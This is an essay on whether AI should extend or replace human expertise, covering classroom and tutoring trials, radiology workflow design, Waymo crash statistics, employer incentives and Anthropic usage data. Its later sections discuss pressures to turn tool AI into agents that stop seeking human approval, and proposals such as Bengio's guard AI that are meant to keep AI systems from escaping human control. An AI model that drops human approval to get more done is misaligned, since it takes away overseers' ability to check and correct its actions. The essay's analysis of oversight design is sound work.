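If an AI system comments on a person's draft, the person still has to write it and so practises the skill. The text remains theirs as long as they judge each comment, but someone who accepts thirty suggested changes without thinking has let the system rewrite the draft.

None of the following trials directly compared AI that critiques people's work with AI that does the work for them, but they show what happened when AI supplied finished work. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a ten-week experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Teachers with an AI assistant used it mostly to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their pupils found lessons less interesting, and the pupils of weaker teachers scored lower on external exams,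 though average results did not change. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that stronger teachers revise the material while weaker ones use it unchanged, but the researchers did not observe lessons or examine the materials to confirm this.

Tutor CoPilot, an AI assistant for tutors, had the opposite effect on weaker practitioners. Stanford researcher Susanna Loeb said in an interview, *What Happens When an AI Assistant Helps the Tutor* (Langreo, 2024), that it suggested ways to respond to a pupil's mistake and left the tutor to choose among them. The assistant raised the share of pupils who mastered a topic from about 62 to 66 per cent, and by 9 percentage points among pupils of weaker tutors. It probably worked because it gave novices expert approaches while they were dealing with a real pupil. The Turkish teachers, by contrast, could hand over a whole evening's preparation.

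AI drafts that a person approves can also work well for the people who receive them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, a report by Google and the education company Eedi, describes a trial with 165 British pupils in which expert tutors checked every message an AI system had drafted. According to Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026), pupils who received these messages solved new problems on the next topic 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent for those who had only human tutors. The tutors approved about three drafts in four with few or no edits. These figures don't show whether the tutors would keep their own skill after years of approving drafts.

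### Evidence that a person can contest

Autor and Manyika observe that two doctors who disagree can look for the reason why, and may arrive at a diagnosis neither had considered. Software that shows its evidence would likewise let a radiologist examine and dispute that evidence.

Earlier experiments found that explanations make no reliable difference, so the type of evidence matters. A radiologist can look at a scan from two years ago and check for herself that the same spot was the same size, which is evidence about the patient. A coloured patch showing which pixels influenced the software only gives her information about the software. She may also know something that settles the question, such as that the patient had pneumonia in that part of the lung. A contestable system would let her enter that fact and see whether the estimate changed.

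Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, blame deskilling on "unstructured delegation" and ask designers to require justifications, signs of uncertainty and a variety of sources. They do not test these measures. In work by Faas and colleagues, experts who checked an AI grader also wanted to see how it reached its decisions and to contribute meaningfully to the work. But reading evidence takes time, and a long list of reasons can make a wrong answer look well researched.

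### Practice without the system

Krakauer advises teaching a skill before introducing the tool, which means learners in a school or hospital will work more slowly for some months than they could with the tool. To keep the skill afterwards, they need to work regularly without the tool, as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators.

*What's Old Is New* (2026) describes a ten-week university probability course that compared two ways of grading. One group had its homework graded. The other still handed in homework, but was graded on its performance in small-group tutorials instead. Students gain nothing by copying ungraded homework from a chatbot, and they have a strong reason to understand it before the tutorial. Both groups sat the same exams in class, and the tutorial group learned more. That may be partly because it worked longer, since the control group could skip its weekly sessions.

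In a hospital, practicing without software may harm patients. A radiologist working alone gets about 80 of 100 scans right, while the software gets about 90. The hospital can avoid this by hiding the software's results until the radiologist has read the scan, then having the software check the reading before the report goes out.

### Tutors that students ignored

Supportive designs can disappoint for a reason the Turkish trial could not show. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The researchers randomly chose which grades in each school would use Khan Academy, a maths practice site, in daily remedial sessions. It came with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that withholds answers and asks guiding questions. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and software.

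The programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as would be expected from Khan Academy without AI, based on other studies. Pupils' limited use of Khanmigo, the AI tutor, may explain why the gain was no larger. In the second year, 96 per cent of pupils tried it, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5 per cent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers to the tutor's questions, though pupils who were cooperating with the tutor might also send these.

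In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers the estimate of 0.14 for pupils who took part for a full year. That is a fair measure of the whole programme, which costs roughly $15 per pupil per year, but it does not separate the effect of the tutor from the effect of the practice.

A trial at the University of Maryland had a worse result. The university's chatbot used each instructor's course materials to answer questions and was not limited to hints. Researchers led by Jing Liu randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer it. Playtech's *AI la facultate* reports that among 1,353 students taking the same courses, those in sections with the chatbot finished 4.12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Across all 2,379 students the gap was 2.88 points, which could be due to chance.

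Fewer than 15 per cent of students with access ever opened the chatbot. If it had harmed only them, each would have had to lose about 28 points to produce the 4.12-point gap, which is hard to believe. In Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026), the provost, Jennifer King Rice, suggested that offering the chatbot may have signalled that AI was acceptable, so students turned to other systems. Students in the sections with the chatbot also seem to have gone to office hours less. There were only 30 instructors, so differences in how they teach and mark could also account for part of the gap.

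Other trials found gains. At Harvard, 194 physics students each took one lesson from an AI tutor and another in an active-learning class. Playtech reports a median test score of 4.5 after the tutor and 3.5 after the class, although the typical student spent 49 minutes with the tutor and the class took about 60. The students took the tests straight after the lessons, so the scores do not show how much they remembered later. Greg Kestin, who co-taught the course, built the tutor from class materials and gave it specific directions on how to frame its answers, according to Harvard Gazette's *What if AI could help students learn* (2025). In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), AI systems that instructors had designed for their own classes raised scores on exams, mostly supervised and on paper, by 0.32 standard deviations. The margin of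 error is wide, from 0.06 to 0.59.

In both of these trials a teacher decided how the AI would fit into the lesson, whereas the Tennessee pupils had to start the conversation and the Maryland instructors had little guidance. The trials differ in too many other ways to prove that this was the cause. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison from the same Tennessee district, where more than 6,000 pupils received practice software with or without built-in AI help. Pupils with AI help were more likely to get their next attempt right after a mistake. A week later, pupils who also had to master each skill before moving on showed small gains on material they had practised, though the evidence is marginal.

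### Friction

Most of these designs make users do something they would rather skip. In an exchange that Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase, one Tennessee pupil told Khanmigo to give them the answer because there was no point in redoing a problem they had already got wrong. Only about 24 of the 3,460 requests that the Maryland students sent their chatbot (0.7 per cent) asked for feedback on their own work. The designs can also slow pupils down. In the trial with 6,000 pupils, AI help after mistakes made each question take longer, so pupils got through fewer of them.

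A company that sells directly to users has little reason to make them think first, because they can switch to a competitor that leaves out this friction. Maryland students who found the university's chatbot tiresome could open ChatGPT in another window. The Turkish pupils with GPT Base misjudged how much they had learned, so users may not notice what they lose by switching. Friction is more likely to last where someone other than the user chooses the software and can measure the user's skill, as a school can with a supervised exam.

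Making answers harder to get is different from making help harder to get. Khanmigo originally did both, since pupils had to open the chat themselves. Khan Academy made the chat open automatically in January 2026, but pupils in the programme still had only about 2.6 chats a week that spring, the same as in the previous autumn, so removing a click was evidently not enough to increase use. Software that responds to a mistake with a specific question is easier to use for a pupil who does not know what to ask.

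### Arrangement C, redesigned

In arrangement C, where the software proposes a diagnosis, the file looks the same whether or not the radiologist studied the scan. The redesign below keeps the software but changes when and how she sees its output.

| Change | Reliance | Skill | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| She records her finding before the software shows its own | no anchor, and agreement becomes informative | she reads every scan unaided | the file shows what she found herself |
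| Where they disagree, the software shows the spot, older scans and measured growth | she weighs evidence instead of choosing between verdicts | she learns which cases she misses | the file shows what she saw before deciding |
| She writes a one-line reason whether she keeps or changes her finding | accepting takes as much work as rejecting | she practises explaining | a patient can ask her about the reason |
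| The software gives a probability and never prints "biopsy" | the prediction cannot settle the choice alone | she practises weighing outcomes with patients | the decision belongs to her and the patient |
| She writes the report and the software looks for omissions | she judges each comment separately | she keeps writing reports | the wording is hers |
| Trainees learn to read scans before they get the software | they can tell when to doubt it | competence comes before temptation | their signature stands for a skill they have |

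For the biopsy decision, the software can report a 10 per cent chance of cancer and add that a biopsy is the better choice if missing a cancer would be more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The 84-year-old patient and her doctor can then discuss that comparison, which they could not do if an engineer had fixed the threshold.

No trial has tested this package. The evidence is strongest for having radiologists read the scan first, because they are prone to anchoring, and weakest for using the software as a critic. A hurried radiologist could defeat the design by entering "nothing found" on every scan to unlock the software's answer. The hospital could catch this by comparing her recorded unaided findings with later biopsies and follow-up scans. It could also use those records to measure her competence continuously, which it cannot do from her finished reports.

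Suppose she spends 2.8 minutes on each of 100 scans and two more minutes on each of the 26 disagreements. The day's reading takes about five and a half hours, 52 minutes longer than without the software, so a hospital that bought the software to read more scans would have each radiologist reading fewer in the same time. To beat the software working alone, she has to settle more than 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly. If she settles 21, the pair gets 93 scans right, three more than the software alone and 13 more than she would alone. If their mistakes overlap, as they probably will when both look at the same image, there will be fewer disagreements and less to gain.

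## When replacement is the better choice, and what pushes deployment towards it

The redesigned arrangement C could make reports slightly more accurate than the software's own, but it takes more of the radiologist's time. A hospital with plenty of radiologists may find this worthwhile, but one with a single radiologist and a long queue could probably use the time better, and might reasonably let the software read some scans by itself.

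Suppose a hospital's only radiologist reads 100 scans a day and gets 90 right, but 150 patients a day need a scan read, so the queue grows by 50 people every day. If software that is right only 80 per cent of the time reads the remaining 50 scans, 40 more patients a day get a correct report. The other ten get a wrong one, which for some of them will be worse than waiting. Still, the fair comparison for these 50 patients is with waiting in the queue, because the radiologist had no time to read their scans.

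Autor and Manyika mostly argue for collaboration, but they concede much of the case for replacement. Experts are scarce because they take years to train. A doctor spends at least four years as a resident, and a pilot must log 1,500 hours before applying for an airline licence. Experts are also inconsistent. Patients do worse after surgery on a Friday than on other days, though thin weekend staffing may explain some of the difference, and people are more likely to get a question wrong when it comes late in a test.

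A person who checks a system can also make it less accurate. In one case, human review lowered the success rate from 90 per cent to 86. Some human skills are not worth preserving, and Autor and Manyika say it would be ridiculous to pilot an office lift from floor to floor. A driverless taxi replaces a hired driver, but it makes a blind passenger more independent.

### The record of driverless taxis

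Driving provides the best evidence, because human drivers crash often and the police keep records. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes their crash rates alongside those of human drivers in the same areas. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

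| | Waymo's figures | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | about 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, people | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Another measure | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes worth reporting to the police |

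Waymo has to report even a scraped bumper, whereas people leave many crashes unreported, including about a third of those that injure someone. Waymo therefore raises the human injury figure when it compares the two. Without that correction, its cars would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues instead filtered the Waymo reports. They read hundreds of them and kept only the incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Because this was a matter of opinion, at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case.

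The two results agree closely, but they rest on very different estimates of how often people crash. In San Francisco, Waymo puts human drivers at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put them at 1.27. Much of the gap is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its taxis work, while the institute's figure covers the whole urban area. Waymo's approach is sensible, since crowded streets are more dangerous, but a benchmark that can change fivefold deserves some suspicion. Waymo's own count for its cars in the city is 0.67, which is 47 per cent below even the institute's lower figure for people.

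Both comparisons use all human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. That is the right group for judging whether a city's streets would be safer, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi would rather know how the Waymo compares with a sober professional in a new car. Nobody publishes that figure. The closest substitute is a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. According to Waymo, its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

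Some Waymo cars crash with nobody inside to be hurt, which makes the company's injury figures look better. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in reportable driverless crashes were empty. But airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, the same as its reduction in injury crashes.

Neither source provides much evidence about deaths. At the human rate in the institute's data, drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, none of them apparently its fault. The newspaper also found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, as the company put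 more cars on the road. More than 80 per cent of this year's crashes caused no apparent injury.

Often the other driver was at fault. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a reporter read 78 reports of crashes serious enough to injure someone or open an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. A careful car can avoid hitting others more easily than it can avoid being hit, which helps to explain why Waymo's smallest listed improvement in injury crashes, 48 per cent, is in rear-end collisions.

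### What a low crash rate leaves out

A driver who misreads a road sign endangers the people nearby, but a fault in Waymo's software can be present in every car at once. In November 2026, the American road safety regulator began examining whether a software update had stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the violations had happened after the company said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

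AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that Waymo has also suspended freeway trips after its cars drove into closed lanes. None of those incidents caused a collision. The crash figures cover only surface streets, so the good record over 271 million miles did not reveal this problem. The figures are also little evidence of how safe other companies' cars are. Cruise, a rival, shut down its driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

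Some critics doubt that safer taxis make cities safer. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) points out that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. That is 0.4 per cent (the article says 2.6), and a fleet that makes up a small part of the city's traffic could hardly change the total either way. The article argues more convincingly that robotaxis may add to traffic by drawing people off buses and trains, which are much safer than cars.

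How much this matters depends on which trips the taxis replace. A Waymo has about 18 per cent as many injury crashes per mile as a human driver, so the fleet reduces injuries if more than about 18 of every 100 miles it drives, including the empty ones, replace miles that somebody would have driven. If the taxis replaced no car trips, every mile they drove would add some risk, so Waymo is mistaken in saying that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80 per cent before crashes increased.

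### When replacement is defensible

The taxis suggest that before any system takes over a person's work, somebody should measure its performance in the setting where it will be used and compare it with what people there would otherwise get. Autor and Manyika describe a General Motors factory that opened in Michigan in 1984 and was supposed to need almost no workers. Its robots tried to fit Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and spray-painted one another, and the company closed it in 1992. Measurement also has to continue after deployment. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that federal data on driverless cars are not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

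The system should also be safe without a human rescuer. Autor and Manyika argue that if an expert must stand by to prevent a catastrophe, the automation has not delivered what was promised. Waymo's cars can request information from a remote employee but have to keep themselves safe in the meantime, usually by stopping. Stopping is not always safe. In October 2025 a routing error sent a car onto a freeway it was not approved for, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles went round it, but a little over two minutes after it stopped, an SUV trying to do the same hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

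Errors should be recoverable where possible, but a death on the road cannot be undone, whether a person or a machine was driving. Where errors are permanent, the system should make clearly fewer of them than people do, and its owner should be able to withdraw it quickly when a fault affects every copy.

Someone must be accountable for the result, and the people affected should know who before anything goes wrong. Responsibility is clear when one company owns the self-driving taxis, writes their software and takes the fares. Under Britain's law on self-driving cars, the responsible party is named in advance.

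Finally, people must be able to do without the skill. If everyone in a city stopped driving, few would miss it while driverless taxis ran. Losing the ability to read scans is more dangerous, because hospitals need it to check whether the software still works.

| Condition | Lift | Driverless taxi on city streets | Software that reports scans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured where it works | yes | yes, in five areas | only if the hospital samples its own scans |
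| Safe without a rescuer | yes, it stops | mostly, but stopping can be dangerous | yes for routine scans, but urgent ones cannot wait for an audit |
| Errors recoverable | passengers wait | some are permanent, but there are fewer than with people | a missed cancer may take a year to appear |
| Somebody answers | the building's owner | the taxi company | the hospital, if it accepts this in advance |
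| Skill people can lose | yes | probably | no, unless some radiologists stay in practice |

Meeting all five conditions would justify handing over a skill, but not a choice that belongs to the person affected. The taxi passenger still picks the destination, and the 84-year-old patient should still decide how much a collapsed lung would matter to her.

### Tool AI and agent AI

Systems often replace people where these conditions fail. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research group that worried about powerful AI for neglecting "tool AI", a design that seemed to avoid the danger. His example was Google Maps, which plans a route far better than a person can but leaves the driving to its user. An agent works out which action would best serve a goal and performs it, whereas a tool AI makes the same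 calculation but shows the user the action, its likely consequences and some alternatives.

This is a looser sense of "tool" than one based on the user's own skill and control. Karnofsky classifies AI by who carries out the action, so software that prints "biopsy" for a hurried doctor to approve is a tool AI, although it has replaced the doctor's judgement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that the proposal assumed the hard parts were already solved. The system would have to know what the user wants, predict the results of each plan, and explain a complicated plan well enough for the user to judge it. A plan for restructuring a company is much harder to inspect than a route on a map.

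The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that the people who build and buy tools are under pressure to turn them into agents. His first reason was that customers will prefer a system that acts, because it is more useful than one that waits for a person to act on its advice. His second was that acting also makes a system better at thinking. A program that can choose which data to examine, run an experiment or look something up will learn more than one that must answer from what it is given. For example, scan-reading software that can fetch a patient's older scans will usually read the new one better.

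Figures from Anthropic, which both builds and uses agents, illustrate the first argument. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August its employees' agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person. An agent that never had to wait could in principle do five times as much, which is a strong incentive to stop asking people for approval.

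There is also evidence that waiting for human input improves results. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that, in November 2025, Claude's success rate on work sent to it by software fell as tasks got longer, reaching 50 per cent at about 3.5 hours. In chat, where users could correct Claude as they went, Anthropic estimated that the rate would reach 50 per cent at around 19 hours. Chat users may also have brought easier tasks or abandoned hopeless ones, and the models have since improved, so the gap is a rough guide at best.

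An AI company doesn't have to build the agent itself, because anyone can write a short program that asks a tool AI what to do, carries out the answer and asks again.

### What employers gain from replacement

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks that engineers, managers and governments favour replacement too much. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he asks readers to imagine that an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, such as herding sheep, making pots and chanting for the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no antibiotics or aeroplanes, because machines that copy existing work add nothing new. Brynjolfsson also worries that workers replaced by a technology lose the power to bargain for a share of the gains, which they would keep if it made them more productive instead.

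Taxes also push firms towards replacement. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of at least 25 per cent, and equipment and software at about 5 per cent. As a rough illustration, if those rates are shares of what a firm pays, a worker who costs 100 before tax costs 133 after it, and a machine that does the same job for 110 costs 116. The firm would buy the machine even though the worker is cheaper before tax.

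*Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), by Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, proposes ending this tax difference. It also proposes public funding for research into AI that complements workers, and a team of AI experts inside government to advise on buying such systems for schools and hospitals. The tax proposal has an advantage over the others because it does not require an official to decide whether software extends workers or replaces them, which is hard because the same language model can do either.

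Pro-worker technology can eliminate jobs too. If a better screen lets each radiologist read twice as many scans, and the number of scans stays the same, the hospital needs half as many radiologists. Whether a tool like this protects employment depends on how much more of the work people want once it becomes cheaper.

So far, employers seem to be replacing people mostly by hiring less. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. One AI company's customers are not a cross-section of employers, but Business Today reports a similar change at Anthropic itself, where junior technical positions fell from 27 to 9 per cent of hiring. Hiring fewer beginners can make sense for each firm, but together these decisions leave fewer people learning the work that future overseers will have to understand.

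### Proposals to stop at tools

Some researchers want governments or laboratories to resist these pressures. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would let companies build systems with one or two of these properties, such as a highly intelligent but narrow program for designing proteins, and would ban systems with all three. His proposals include limits on computing power and strict legal liability for companies whose systems come close to having all three.

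Such limits weaken as developers learn to do more with the same computing power, and a country that adopted them alone would worry about falling behind. Aguirre's proposal has also become harder to carry out since he made it. Claude, a general-purpose model, can already work on its own for hours, so governments would now have to take away something people use. His supporters can answer that people used leaded petrol too, and governments removed it anyway.

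Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a different design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would form theories about the world and answer questions with honest estimates of its uncertainty, but would have no goals of its own. It could speed up research, and it could act as a safeguard on an AI agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

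Gwern's argument applies here too, because an AI that cannot run its own experiments may learn more slowly than one that can. Bengio and his colleagues recognise another danger, which is that someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve a goal. The guard is the more practical half of the plan, since it can work alongside agents that already exist. Somebody still has to decide how high a chance of harm is too high, just as an engineer sets the threshold for "biopsy".

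Both proposals are mainly meant to keep AI systems from escaping human control, and they would do less for human skill. A doctor who accepts every answer from a system without goals loses practice as fast as one who accepts every answer from an agent.

### What people do with Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index series has the most detailed published figures on whether people hand over work or share it. Claude produces the measures by answering set questions about anonymised transcripts (Anthropic, 2026). Each conversation falls into one of five types. "Directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a whole task, and "feedback loops", in which the user returns with corrections, count as automation. Taking turns with Claude on a task, asking it to check something and asking it for an explanation count as augmentation.

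In August 2025 automation overtook augmentation in chat for the first time. By November, according to The Decoder, automation had fallen to 45 per cent, with augmentation at 52 per cent, and directive conversations had dropped from 39 to 32 per cent of the total. Augmentation reached 53 per cent in February 2026, PPC Land reports. Automation is much more common among businesses that build Claude into their own software, accounting for 77 per cent of this use in a report Anthropic published in September 2025. Anthropic (2026) found that this share had fallen sharply by February 2026, while coding work was moving into this kind of use, so a change in the mix of tasks may explain some of the drop.

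These categories match extension and replacement only loosely. For example, a person who writes an email and asks Claude to make it more casual counts as automating, although the message is theirs, and a student who asks for an explanation and copies it into an essay counts as learning. Because the unit of analysis is the conversation, a request for a recipe counts as much as an afternoon of programming by an agent.

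Anthropic's June 2026 report rated how much people left to Claude's judgement, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme) (Anthropic, 2026). The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its coding agent, than in its chat and office products, and about two thirds of the difference came from people handing over more of the same kind of task. The typical chat conversation that produced a blog post went back and forth 13 times, while the typical Claude Code session contained one human prompt. Claude Code more often runs on Anthropic's strongest models, but a gap remained between sessions on the same model. People evidently delegate more when the product makes delegating easy, which supports the view that tools gradually become replacements through their design as well as people's choices.

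Anthropic also linked about 9,700 people's usage to their survey answers. Those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding another job, and they reported learning as much as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that enthusiasts may simply delegate more, and that people can lose skills while reporting that they learn. The Turkish pupils who misjudged their own progress are a reason to take the second caution seriously.

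### A forecast from August 2025

Autor and Manyika compared automating expert work to crossing a canyon, where jumping halfway is no use. They predicted that AI would probably not be ready to make the jump "in a meaningful sense for most of the next decade". Fifteen months later, their forecast looks too cautious for tasks with a clear test of success. Claude did much of the work on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best human expert it was compared with. Waymo's taxis were already carrying passengers without drivers when the forecast appeared, as Autor and Manyika noted.

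Whole jobs are harder to replace. Employees at Anthropic still direct the agents and spend a growing part of their time supervising them, and the companies Anthropic interviewed mostly kept their staff. The remaining obstacle is largely reliability, and we can roughly estimate how long it might last. Margondai and colleagues cite research in which the length of task that AI can finish half the time has doubled about every seven months. The data fit a model in which the risk of failure is the same in every hour of work. Under this model, an AI that finishes tasks of length *h* half the time has a chance of 0.5 raised to the power *t*/*h* of finishing a task of length *t*.

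Suppose an agent finishes half of the tasks that take a skilled person a 40-hour week. By this formula, it finishes 99 per cent of tasks only if they take a person about 35 minutes or less, 69 times shorter. Reaching a 99 per cent success rate on week-long tasks would take about six more doublings, or three and a half years at one doubling every seven months. Reaching 99.9 per cent would take about five and a half years. Most of a decade is therefore a plausible wait for work that needs near-perfect reliability, but a long one for work that can tolerate an occasional failure. Faster progress would shorten both waits.

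The difference matters most to employers who have cut back on hiring beginners. If a trainee needs four years to become good enough to check an agent's work, a firm that stops hiring trainees in 2026 will be short of new checkers from 2030. On the shorter estimate, its agents' work may hardly need checking by then. On the longer one, the firm will depend on its existing experienced staff for at least another year and a half, and some of them will have retired.
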